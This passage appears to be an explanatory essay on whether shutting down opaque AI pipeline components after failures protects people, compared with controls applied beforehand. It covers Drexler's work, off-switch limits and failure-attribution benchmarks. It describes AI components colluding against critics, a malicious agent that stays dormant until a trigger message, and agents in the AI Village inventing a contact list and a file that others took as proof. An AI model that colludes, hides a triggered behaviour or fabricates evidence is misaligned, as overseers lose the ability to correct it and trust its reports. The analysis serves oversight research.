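# Removing opaque AI components after a failure versus controlling them beforehand

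## Removal, prior control and the argument between them

Removal and prior control are two ways to limit the harm an AI system can do when nobody can read the reasons for its behaviour. Removal (ex post) means shutting down or replacing part of the system after something has gone wrong. Prior control (ex ante) applies limits, checks or approvals before an action takes effect. An organisation can use both. Removal is attractive because it lets the system run at full speed until it fails. Whether removal also protects people depends on what those in charge can find out when the system fails, and how soon.

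The question arises for AI systems with several components. A component is a separately replaceable part, such as a language model, an agent (a model that software allows to act by itself over many steps) or a module that uses tools. Components form a pipeline when they pass work to one another and together produce one result. The overseers are the people, with any tools they use, who may stop, replace or restrict components. A component is opaque when overseers can observe its behaviour but cannot read the reasons for it. Neural networks are opaque almost by default, because the intermediate numbers they compute seldom mean anything to a human reader. A component that prints an explanation of what it has done is still opaque if overseers cannot tell whether the explanation gives the real reason.

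### Five components and a switch

Suppose a company with an online shop uses a pipeline of five opaque components to maintain its software. When an employee types a request, a planner breaks it into steps, a researcher looks up how the existing software and database work, a coder writes the change, a reviewer checks it, and a deployer installs it on the live system. An engineer can switch off any of the five in two minutes and has a replacement ready for each.

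The pipeline works well for months. Then an employee asks for a clean-up of duplicate customer accounts, and the change that goes live merges the records of different people who share a name and a postcode. No component reports an error. When the complaints come in, the engineer can still switch off a component in two minutes, but does not know which of the five to switch off, and switching one off will not separate the merged records. Attribution is the task of finding out which component, and which of its steps, caused a failure.

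### Drexler's case for living with opacity

The engineer K. Eric Drexler makes the strongest case that companies can tolerate opaque components, in two technical reports for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a later essay. His argument does not depend on anyone learning to read neural networks. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes a difficult scenario in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, they are effectively opaque, commercial pressure will put them to use regardless, and nobody has a full solution to the dangers. He then looks for what overseers could still control.

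The main one is information. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, roughly the size of the most compact specification of a system, and the procedure goes as follows. A capable AI system rewrites a learning system with a single aim, to make the product as small as possible while it still passes tests of general learning ability. In his notation:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

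The first argument does the rewriting, the second is the system that it rewrites, and the third is the measure of success. The rewriting tends to drop facts about the world, because they take up space and a good learner can pick them up later. Drexler's example is vocabulary. Infants learn to speak without starting from any, and even a very clever system can't guess a Chinese dictionary that it has never seen. The rewriting also tends to drop plans aimed at the outside world, since a specific plan contains many specific facts. Overseers then teach each copy of the stripped-down learner one audited subject and link the resulting specialists through fixed interfaces, which accept only, for instance, mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. Drexler writes that needlessly complex structures "need not be understood to be discarded", and nobody has to locate a bad structure to remove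 it.

Four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) expanded the idea into a general picture of advanced AI, with a large collection of services that each have bounded tasks in place of one all-purpose agent. Drexler argues that overseers still have considerable control at the boundary of an opaque component, because they choose what information goes in, how much memory and computing time it gets, and whether it keeps anything from one task to the next. These limits also apply to whole pipelines, because a component cannot pass on information it never had, even in a code that no human can read.

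Pressure to keep costs down also helps limit what a component does. A component that has to deliver results quickly and cheaply has no spare computing time for demanding activities that don't help its task. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that need little computing time, and merging the wrong accounts takes no longer than merging the right ones.

The 2019 report also suggests ways to monitor components without reading them. If a component must call on other services for its subtasks, the pattern of calls reveals what its task involves. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would be expected to call services for food preparation, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning. Overseers can also train a second network to extract a particular kind of information from the component's internal numbers. If the extraction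 works, the information is there. Drexler restricts this test to representations that are not "adversarially opaque", meaning built to hide something.

Another approach is competition, in which several systems propose answers and others criticise them, so that any one critic can expose a misleading proposal. Drexler answers the standard worry, that very capable systems would collude, by arguing that collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar actors that interact repeatedly and can see each other's moves. Designers can instead use many actors with different histories and opposed objectives, each of which makes a single decision and remembers nothing afterwards. He concludes that adding more untrusted components can make the whole system safer if the architecture is suitable.

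The later essay calls this arrangement an "open agency". In Drexler's scheme, generative models produce many plans on request, most of which go unused. Independent critics help people choose among the rest. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, and monitoring guides its revision. Because a plan must pass between components, it exists as a description outside any single network, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Drexler allows that a single agent may work well for narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving a car. He also notes that the scheme describes roles, and that one large model could in principle fill all of them. If the same model fills the roles of both coder and reviewer, switching one off and starting a fresh copy may change very little.

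Drexler still holds this position. In January 2025, he published the essay "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" in the newsletter *AI Prospects*.

On the optimistic view, nobody needs to know why the online shop's coder writes what it writes. The company gives the coder only the files it needs, wipes its memory after each job, has rival coders compete, has critics check the results, and replaces any component that turns out badly. Replacement is more an inference from Drexler's design than a thesis he defends at length. He values modularity for "fault isolation" and describes components as stable, task-focused and upgradable in light of experience, so replacing a bad one is a small further step.

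### Which of these safeguards are removal

Drexler's safeguards differ in when they act, and it helps to sort them by that, with the five-component pipeline as the test case.

| Safeguard | What it could look like in the company's pipeline | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on information | The coder never receives customers' payment details | Prior control |
| Fixed interfaces | The planner can send the coder only a specification in a set format | Prior control |
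| Same starting state for every task | The researcher keeps nothing from yesterday's job | Prior control |
| Competing proposals and critics | Three coders each write a change, and several reviewers look for flaws before the deployer installs one | Prior control |
| Small steps with budgets | The deployer may alter a hundred records and must then stop | Prior control |
| Monitoring of plans and calls | An alarm sounds when a change touches data outside its task | Prior control if the alarm halts the change, otherwise an aid to removal |
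| Restart from an earlier checkpoint | The company puts last month's version of the coder back into service | Removal |
| Upgrade after experience in use | The company replaces the reviewer after the failure | Removal |

Most items on the list work before an action takes effect. Competition can look like removal because it discards so many proposals, but nobody has carried out those proposals yet, and the components that produced them usually stay in service.

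Checkpoints (saved copies of a system's state) can be used for both prior control and removal. Starting every task from the same checkpoint is prior control, because it prevents a component from accumulating information. Drexler also suggests that developers who worry about an opaque system's behaviour could restart its development from a "non-problematic" checkpoint. This combines removal with rollback, the return of a system or its data to an earlier saved state. It raises the same difficulty that the engineer has with the switch, because somebody must know which checkpoint was still free of the problem.

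So the full position is mainly a case for prior control at the boundaries of components, with removal as a backstop. A company that concludes only that opaque components are acceptable because it can replace them is relying on the least supported part of that position. In 2015 Drexler warned that safe components can combine into a risky system and that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves. In 2019 he wrote that the measures mitigate the problem of controlling powerful agents without solving it, and he called for further study of services that, once coupled, begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Removal would be especially ill-suited to that kind of failure, since there may be no single bad component to take out.

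### The argument against relying on removal

The opposing argument grants that the switch works. It has five premises.

1. Removal changes only what a component does from then on. If the engineer switches off the coder, it writes no more code, but the change that is already live goes on merging accounts.
2. To use removal well, overseers have to notice the harm, find its source and act.
3. They have to finish all three within the recovery window, which is the time from a harmful action to the moment its harm can no longer be undone at acceptable cost.
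4. Opacity slows the noticing and the finding. The engineer can read what the reviewer approved but not why it approved it.
5. Some actions have no recovery window. If the shop's system sends one customer's order history to another, no later step makes the recipient unread it.

Therefore removal alone does not give overseers control over all harms.

The conclusion does not depend on the whole list. If removing a component can only prevent later harm, and at least one harmful action is irreversible from the start, then removal cannot undo some harm. This is true whether or not the component is opaque. The company would be in the same position if a perfectly transparent component had sent out the order history.

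The premises about noticing, finding and opacity extend the conclusion to harm that somebody could have undone in time. Suppose the company can easily separate the merged records for a week, after which new orders and refunds make them too hard to separate. The switch takes only two minutes, so meeting that deadline depends mostly on how long the merging goes unnoticed and how long the engineer then takes to trace the fault to its source. This broader claim depends on how quickly complaints arrive, how good the logs are and how long the records stay separable, all of which vary between systems. The argument might not apply at all to a company with good logs and a long window, and removal would then work well for this kind of fault.

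The word "alone" also matters, because the argument opposes only the belief that the power to switch components off is enough. Separating the records again means repairing the company's data, which the switch does not do. A company with the switch and good backups is much better off than one with only the switch, and the argument does not rule this out.

### The off switch in a paper of October 2026

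*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a recent paper about threats to civilisation, makes much the same argument in a section on why a simple off switch may not be sufficient. The paper is a conceptual analysis of how one failure could lead to another. It gives no probability of extinction, and its section on the off switch contains no measurements, so it is relevant to the structure of the argument but not to how often removal comes too late.

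When a model runs on known infrastructure, operators can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware, which is practical and effective in many settings. Shutdown is less dependable when the dangerous activity extends beyond the model, because it then works only if overseers identify the danger in time, can localise it to components within their reach, and can interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard.

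The five premises already contain the first two of those conditions, but the risk of creating a greater hazard is a useful addition. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The online shop could probably survive a day without software changes. A hospital whose medication orders ran through a similar pipeline would have to weigh the fault against the stoppage, which would also take time.

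They also distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. In the shop, the merged records feed other software that sends parcels and invoices, and that software keeps running after all five components are turned off.

To organise these points, Sienicki and Sienicki write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

C_int = f(L_loc, O_obs, A_auth, I_iso, D_dep, B_red)

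L_loc is the ability to localise the relevant process, O_obs the observability of behaviour that has consequences, A_auth the availability of someone with effective authority to intervene, and I_iso the ability to isolate or interrupt components. D_dep is the dependence of important functions on the system, and B_red the availability of independent fallback capacity. The paper does not specify f or calibrate any of the factors, so the formula is best read as a checklist. The engineer's two-minute switch, in authorised hands, provides authority and isolation but does not change the other four factors. The paper adds that redundancy can help or hinder a shutdown, because a spare system can keep the service going but extra running copies of the faulty process make it harder to stop.

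The section makes its most important concession to the other side when it discusses detection. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which overseers detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. But they allow that the steps can overlap, and that automated limits or a precautionary shutdown can respond to a warning signal before any human understands what is wrong. The engineer could stop the whole pipeline at the first odd complaint, without knowing whether the planner or the coder was at fault. They add that some safeguards prevent hazardous actions without anyone having detected a specific danger, which amounts to prior control.

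The concession does not cover consequences that already exist. Once people or other systems have acted on harmful outputs, stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier damage. A precautionary shutdown also doesn't help if no warning signal arrives, as in the shop, where nothing looks wrong until customers complain.

Sienicki and Sienicki are closer to Drexler on opacity than their paper's title might suggest. They deny that effective oversight requires people to review every action or understand every internal computation. They ask instead that a human reviewer have good enough evidence, time to weigh it, and both the right and the practical ability to change what happens next. Without these, approval becomes a formality. Automated checks, bounded permissions and independent authorisation, which are also mostly forms of prior control, can keep the important activity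 within limits that people can assess.

They also describe a slower kind of delay, which they call control lag. It occurs when a company connects a system to new tools, or runs it at larger scale, before updating its tests and procedures. Consequential changes then come at shorter intervals than the time overseers need to assess them and respond, which they write as τ_capability < τ_response. Control lag can add to the delay between a harmful action and its discovery, because out-of-date checks are more likely to miss the early signs. They note that existing restrictions may happen to cover a change, and that a company can postpone deployment until its safeguards are ready.

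### Where the writers disagree

None of these writers disputes that removing a component affects only what happens afterwards. Putting last month's coder back into service, for example, does not help customers the failure has already harmed.

The claim that overseers must find the source of a failure is too broad. Sienicki and Sienicki qualify it with their precautionary shutdown, and Drexler's remark about discarding what one does not understand also suggests that it needs qualifying. A more careful claim is that overseers must find the source only when they want to remove one component and keep the rest working. But being able to do that is what makes a pipeline of replaceable components attractive, so even the narrower claim weakens the optimistic position.

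Neither side disputes the recovery window or denies that some actions are irreversible. Drexler's small steps are in effect a way to work within that window, because a deployer that must stop after a hundred records has done limited harm by the time somebody notices. In the design process that Drexler sketches, products are screened and compared with rivals before anyone uses them. If such a check can block an irreversible action, it is a gate and provides the protection.

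The open disagreement is about opacity. Drexler holds that opacity inside components need not greatly impair understanding at the level where they do their work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, took an opposing view in a 2017 Facebook comment that *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* quotes. He imagined a company whose research AI seems to obey orders safely and then goes wrong. One cause he listed was that nobody could really read the system's preferences, because it consisted of neural nets acting on a representation of the world built by other neural nets, and some of its parts were modifying themselves.

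This is an informal forecast about preferences, whereas the engineer at the shop may be looking for an ordinary mistake. It also describes a different kind of system. Drexler's components stay fixed between upgrades and do not rewrite themselves, so part of the disagreement is about what companies will choose to build. Yudkowsky's other point still applies to Drexler's systems. When one network takes its input from another, that input may be as unreadable as the networks' inner workings. Fixed interfaces are the natural solution, if designers will accept the restriction.

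The shop's pipeline shows the limits of that answer. If the five components communicate only in plain English or ordinary program code, and the company keeps every message, the engineer can see that the planner asked for duplicates to be merged, the researcher reported that name and postcode identify a customer, the coder wrote a rule to match, and the reviewer passed it. These records probably save days of work, but they don't settle which component to replace. The researcher may have misread the database, or it may have given a fair answer to the question the planner asked, and the reviewer let the mistake through in either case.

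## What it means for one component to be at fault

When the engineer asks which of the five components was at fault, they may be asking which one caused the harm, which one violated the instructions and standards the company had set for it, or which one the company should replace to prevent the failure from happening again. The decision to remove a component depends on the third question. Answering the first two helps only when they identify the component that should be replaced, and often they don't.

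If the coder follows every instruction but isn't good enough at databases, it causes the harm without breaking any duty, and a better coder would prevent a repeat. If the reviewer approves every change unread in a month when all of them happen to be sound, it has broken its duty but caused no harm so far, and the company should still replace it. If the planner faithfully passes on an employee's badly worded request, the accounts would not have merged without its message, but a new planner will receive requests worded just as badly.

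Research on attribution mostly deals with cause and duty, often without separating them. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of systems built from several language-model agents, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that attribution still has no agreed definition. Some studies look for a responsible component and step, others for a type of error or a flaw in the whole workflow. They warn against confusing where a failure appears, what triggered it and which component is primarily responsible. They add that most methods assume a single cause, and that evaluations seldom check whether a diagnosis leads to a working repair, which is the check that matters most for removal.

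### The earliest decisive error

A common way to test whether an action caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. You change the action, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the harm disappears.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a formal definition on the same idea. They write a run of the pipeline as a sequence τ of states and actions, with one component acting at each step. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that component i made at step t. Replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later actions adjust. If the altered run, τ^(i,t), succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error:

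Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues hold the component that made the earliest one responsible for the failure.

A missed error in the shop shows how this works. The planner asks for a change that merges accounts with the same email address. The coder mistakenly matches on name and postcode, the reviewer passes the code, and the deployer installs it. Correcting the coder's action would have made the run succeed. So would correcting the reviewer's, because a rejected change goes back to the coder. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the coder is responsible because its error came first.

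Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a rule that gives the opposite verdict on the same facts. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs, and for each one they look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure

When a reviewer has the job of catching the coder's mistake, the run is recoverable until the reviewer approves the code, so the reviewer is responsible.

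Applying this rule takes more than the record of what happened. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the deployer nearly always had some chance of refusing the change. On a strict reading, failure becomes inevitable only when the deployer installs the code, so the deployer would be responsible for most failures. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking which later component was explicitly responsible for checking. That seems sensible, but it adds duty to what looks like a definition of cause.

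Missed errors are common. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, re-examined the 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues collected. In 58.7 per cent of them, a verifier or coordinator did not flag the decisive error but was not the component labelled responsible. Zhang and colleagues also report that several components often made mistakes in the same run. Their annotators then had to choose the most severe mistake, a judgement that the paper calls subtle and sometimes subjective. That mistake need not be the earliest, so the labels may not always follow the formula.

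The company can't use either rule to decide what to replace. Suppose the coder makes this kind of error in one change out of 50, and the reviewer misses one in ten of them. One change in 500 then goes live with the error. A coder that makes half as many errors would reduce that to one in 1,000, and so would a reviewer that misses half as many. The better choice depends on which improvement is cheaper, and perhaps on how much the company gains from a good reviewer also catching other components' mistakes. The company can't settle that from one failed run, because a single run doesn't show how often the coder makes the error.

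### Two errors that are each enough

In a double error, either component's mistake is enough to cause the failure, whereas the missed error needed two components to go wrong together. Suppose the coder again matches records by name and postcode, but the problem shows up only on live data, so the reviewer had no chance to see it. Independently, the deployer runs an old clean-up script that merges accounts by the same rule. Either mistake alone would have merged the records of strangers.

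By the but-for test, neither component caused the failure, which can't be right. If you correct the coder's work, the old script still merges the accounts, and if you stop the script, the coder's rule still merges them.

The definition of a decisive error avoids this result by assuming that, after the correction, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Correcting the coder's error therefore also removes the deployer's later error, and the run succeeds. Correcting the deployer's error doesn't help, because the coder's earlier error remains. The coder's error is therefore the only decisive one. But if a company replaces the coder on this basis, the records will merge again, because the real deployer is unchanged.

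The phrase has other problems. If it means only that later components respond to the corrected input in their usual way, the deployer still runs its script, and neither component counts as at fault under the definition. Taken literally, the phrase makes even a harmless mistake by the planner decisive, because correcting that mistake also corrects everything that followed. Zhang and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they say that not every mistake leads to failure.

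Replaying the run is of limited help in assigning fault. Chen and colleagues tested suspected steps by changing the instructions at each one and rerunning the pipeline, but they observed only the next three steps. They explain that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step may not rescue the run. Their test can show that a step went wrong, but they don't claim it shows what caused the overall failure.

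### Degrees and shares of responsibility

If several components contribute to a failure, a number for each may be more informative than a single name. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one such measure in 2004, and Du and Chen build on it. A component's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that component. In the missed error, the outcome already depends on the coder and on the reviewer, so k is 0 and both have degree 1. In the double error, the coder's action makes a difference only once somebody has corrected the deployer's. So k is 1, and each has degree 1/2. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total and need not add up to 1.

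The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the blame into shares. To calculate them, we start with all components acting correctly and put their errors back one at a time, in every possible order. A component's share is the average amount that its error adds to the failure when we put it back. In the missed error, the run fails only when the second error goes in. Each component comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. In the double error, the run fails as soon as the first error goes in, and each component again gets 1/2.

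| Test | Missed error (coder and reviewer) | Double error (coder and deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Earliest decisive error | Coder | Coder |
| Earliest inevitable step | Reviewer | Coder |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, although replacing one component is enough in the first and not in the second. The degree of responsibility does distinguish the two cases. In cases this simple, 1 divided by the degree is the number of components the company has to fix together, which is one for the missed error and two for the double error. But the degree still doesn't help the company choose between the coder and the reviewer.

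### What happens when duties count

Audita is an auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots, which Du and Chen presented in August 2026. Every component must sign its messages and cite the messages it acted on. When something goes wrong, the system drops the actions whose effects never reached the outcome and computes degrees of responsibility for the rest. It then reruns the incident to confirm that removing each reported cause would have lowered the risk of harm. The rerun is exact only if the company can run the same models with fixed settings. For supplier-hosted models, it gives a statistical estimate.

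The result for each component has four parts, taken from the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. A component is culpable only if it broke a declared duty and helped cause the harm. The careless reviewer that harmed nobody in a lucky month therefore broke its duty but is not culpable.

Du and Chen tried this on a pipeline that answers school mathematics problems. It has a planner, three solvers working in parallel, an aggregator whose declared duty is to combine their answers in a prescribed way, and a verifier. They injected faults into three sets of 480 cases. A solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 138 of the 145 incidents they analysed, although they had expected joint causes to be rare. (The paper gives a range of 95 to 98 per cent across the three sets, but one of its counts, 43 of 47, comes to 91 per cent.) The aggregator was a cause so often because it would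 have prevented nearly all of these failures if it had carried out its duty properly, and in the same way any component with a duty to stop errors becomes a cause of nearly every error it lets through.

They then scored several methods by how far their answers were from the correct assignment of responsibility, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
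| Changing one action at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties, given the right answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, not given the right answers | 0.159 |

The gap between the last two rows is well within the variation across the three sets. The gap between Audita with and without duties is larger, but Du and Chen defined the correct assignment in terms of duties, so a method that ignores them is bound to score worse. The experiment therefore shows that duties change the verdict, but not that they make it more accurate. The Shapley value also had a lower error than Audita on the smallest of the three language models tested (0.041 against 0.111).

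They also found that changing only the duty standard, with the causal facts fixed, flipped the finding of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases. A company could therefore move the fault from the coder to the reviewer by rewriting the reviewer's job description after a failure, without changing how either behaves.

Duties are sometimes a better guide than causes to which component should be replaced. In one attack Du and Chen constructed, a malicious component behaves well until it sees a message from an innocent one, then issues a harmful command that cites the message. The innocent component is then a real but-for cause of the harm. In all 600 incidents they ran with this attack and a similar one, the innocent component's degree of responsibility rose to 1, but Audita never found it culpable. Replacing it might stop this particular harm, but the malicious component could wait for a different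 message.

Judging fault by duties fails in the opposite case, when the coder follows every rule but isn't good enough. Du and Chen prove that any standard that judges components only on their own recorded messages and inputs has this gap. If components can make mistakes while following the rules, no such standard can both clear every component that follows them and catch every wrong output that causes harm.

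In a simulated factory, a single repair guided by Audita prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as a random repair with the same budget. This is encouraging, but a random repair is a weak baseline, and Audita has not yet been tested on physical robots.

### Failures with no faulty component

In the examples so far, at least one component has made a mistake. Now suppose the coder writes dates with the day first and the deployer reads them with the month first. Their specifications require a date but not a particular format. An employee asks the pipeline to merge duplicate accounts created since 3 April. The coder writes 03/04, which the deployer reads as 4 March, so it also merges a month of accounts that nobody meant to include.

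If either component had used the other's format, the failure would not have happened, so both are but-for causes with degree 1. Neither broke a duty. A decisive error has to be a mistake, and neither component made one until somebody decides which format is right. The Shapley value depends on the same decision, because its baseline is all components acting correctly. The deployer gets the whole share if the day should come first, and the coder gets it if the month should.

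Safety engineers have long known that accidents can happen when no component fails. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a matter of keeping a whole system within set limits, whereas older methods look for broken parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the model to AI and note that risk can arise even when every component behaves as intended. They have so far analyzed only a simple arrangement and leave systems with several AI agents for later work.

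Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* why the older methods miss such hazards. Fault trees trace an accident back to the failure of individual parts, and failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail, so neither captures a hazard that lies between two working parts. Their example is a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents, that uses coding agents internally. Code review there examines one change at a time, and the documents name nobody who watches how the security policies shift as changes accumulate. Each change could pass a proper review while the overall protection weakens. Carlucci and colleagues note that real developers may have someone in this role without saying so publicly.

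The remedy for the date clash is to state the date format in the specification. Replacing the coder would work only if the new one happened to write the month first. Replacement can also cause this kind of failure. A pipeline may work because two components follow the same unwritten convention, and replacing a good coder with one that doesn't follow it would break the pipeline.

### Diffuse causation

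The date clash involves two components and one identifiable moment, but some failures can't be narrowed down even that far. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three ways the search for a cause can fail. The record may be incomplete. The decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They call this last situation diffuse causation, and say that the outcome can be attributed only to the whole set of participating agents.

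They think better record-keeping would solve the first two problems. It would plainly fix incomplete records, but the missed error suggests that it would not be enough to identify the decisive step. The engineer in that case has every message, and which step counts as decisive still depends on the definition.

Diffuse causation can come from gradual drift. Suppose the shop's components remember past jobs. Over some months, the planner begins to call any two similar accounts duplicates. The researcher adopts this usage in its notes, the coder writes looser rules to fit the notes, and the reviewer compares each rule with those it has approved before. Every step makes sense given the previous one, but the pipeline eventually merges accounts that belong to different people. Reid and colleagues call this shared-understanding drift and stress that it needs no initial error. Wiping each component's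 memory after every job, as Drexler recommends, would make it much less likely.

Even when there is an initial error, finding the component that made it may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Switching off o3 would probably have prevented this at the start but not two days later, because by then the false belief was in a shared file and in the other agents' memories.

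Engineers who use AI tools to find the component at fault may not notice when there isn't one. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents for which no component was responsible and prompted language models to identify the component at fault. The models selected a component every time, although the instructions explicitly allowed the answer "none".

Reid and colleagues also separate causal attribution, which identifies the agent behind an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised the agent's action. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Principal attribution fails when several people share the account an agent uses, when an agent serves many people and nobody logs who set each task, or when the company's records don't link agents to accountable owners. The shop's engineer could establish that the deployer merged the accounts and still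 not know whose request it was carrying out. This matters for removal if the request was the problem, since replacing components won't change what employees ask for.

Reid and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand who is accountable for each part of a system, so that someone can be held accountable without first identifying the one component that caused a failure. This gives customers someone who must answer for the damage, but it doesn't help engineers work out which component to switch off.

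### What removal can mean in each case

"The faulty component" refers to exactly one component when four conditions hold: correcting that component alone would have prevented the failure, no other component was responsible for catching the error, the error came from a lasting tendency of the component rather than from chance or a bad request, and the replacement lacks that tendency. A coder that regularly mishandles postcodes, in a pipeline without a reviewer, could meet all four.

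Finding a replacement that doesn't repeat the old component's error is harder than it looks. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A new coder from a different supplier may therefore make the same error as the old one. If the coder and the deployer run on the same model, their errors may both come from a single fault in that model, in which case the model is the component to replace.

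When the conditions don't hold, there is no single culprit to remove. After a missed error, the company can improve either the coder or the reviewer. Its choice is a judgement about future performance and doesn't clear the other component. After a double error, it has to deal with both components. An engineer who swaps the five components one at a time, and puts each original back when the failure persists, will wrongly clear all of them. Testing every pair would find the fault, but five components make ten pairs, and larger pipelines have many more.

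Fixing the date clash means replacing a line in a specification, which the switch can't reach. Drift would require replacing the habits and memories that all five components have built up together. Gradual drift also leaves no clear date for choosing a clean checkpoint.

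## How often the faulty component is found

Even if a failure has one faulty component and everyone accepts the same definition of fault, overseers still have to find that component. Since 2025, researchers have tested automated methods for this by collecting failed runs of real pipelines, asking people to label the component and step responsible, and counting how often a method gives the same answer. In the best recent results on long runs, the method identifies the right component about half the time and the right step about a quarter of the time. On short runs, it identifies the right component roughly 70 per cent of the time and the right step roughly 50 per cent of the time.

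The two scores matter for different decisions. The shop's engineer needs to know only the faulty component to choose what to switch off. Knowing the faulty step helps the engineer judge which later work may be contaminated, and so how much data to check. The step also helps expose lucky guesses, since a blind guess among five components is right a fifth of the time.

### Half an hour of expert time

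The first large test was Who&When, the collection of 184 failures for which Zhang and colleagues wrote their definition of a decisive error. The failures came from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled all but one of these systems, building a new team of agents for each question. The exception was Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand. The tasks were questions someone might give an assistant, and they required web searches, files and several steps of reasoning.

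Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each failure, they named the faulty component, the faulty step and the reason for the failure, and noted whether they were sure. Each expert was unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels. They discussed these cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Sometimes they needed more than the log. When a browsing agent failed to find a fact, for example, an expert had to visit the same websites to check whether it was there.

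Twenty-seven minutes is not long if the failure matters and an expert is available. But these runs averaged only 22 steps, and the experts knew beforehand that every run had failed. A company whose pipeline fails dozens of times a day could hardly spend half an hour on each failure, so it would want to automate the work.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using language models to find the faulty component and the step where the error occurred. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the component and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On Magentic-One's runs, which are longer, the highest accuracy for the step was 8.77 per cent.

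### What better records add

Some of that difficulty came from the Who&When logs, which record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission alone rules out reliable attribution in at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When. In the shop, the engineer would see the researcher's report that name and postcode identify a customer, but not the question the planner had asked.

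Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant benchmark also keeps the inputs, each component's settings and a description of the system's design. Its failures come from a single agent that repairs software, a system that assembles a new team for each task, and Magentic-One. The researchers gave a language model tools for searching the record, then withheld parts of the record to see how far accuracy fell.

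| What the model had to work with | Right component (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs, settings and design | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| Full record | 66 | 30 |
| Full record, and the ability to re-run the system | 67 | 33 |
| Full record, right answer unknown | 59 | 26 |
| Full record and re-running, right answer unknown | 61 | 28 |

Without records of the inputs, settings and design, accuracy in finding the faulty step falls by almost half, while accuracy in finding the faulty component falls by less than a fifth. Re-running the system from a suspected step adds about three points to step accuracy and one to component accuracy. A company that has to choose should therefore prioritize complete records over a way to replay failures. Even with both, the model identifies the wrong component in a third of cases.

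In the last two rows, the model did not have the correct answer, which is closer to an overseer's usual position. In the other rows, it could compare the failed run with the benchmark's correct answer. Nobody has a list of which of the shop's accounts are really duplicates, for example, because the company would not have needed the pipeline if it had one. In every row, though, the model knew that the run had failed, which an overseer may not know.

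In Magentic-One's runs, errors were also harder to find the earlier they occurred. The model found the right step in 8 per cent of cases when the error fell in the first third of the run, 19 per cent when it fell in the middle and 52 per cent when it came near the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a bad division of the task, leaves no visible sign until later work fails. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors come early, where the model is least likely to find them. The other two systems did not show this link between timing and difficulty, so it may have more to do with how Magentic-One explores and replans than with early errors in general.

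### Longer runs

A pipeline that maintains software can take hundreds of steps on one job. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution at that scale, using 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The tasks include software repair, command-line work and web browsing, but 60 per cent of the runs are travel planning. The errors occurred naturally. In the median run, the decisive error occurs 48 steps before the end.

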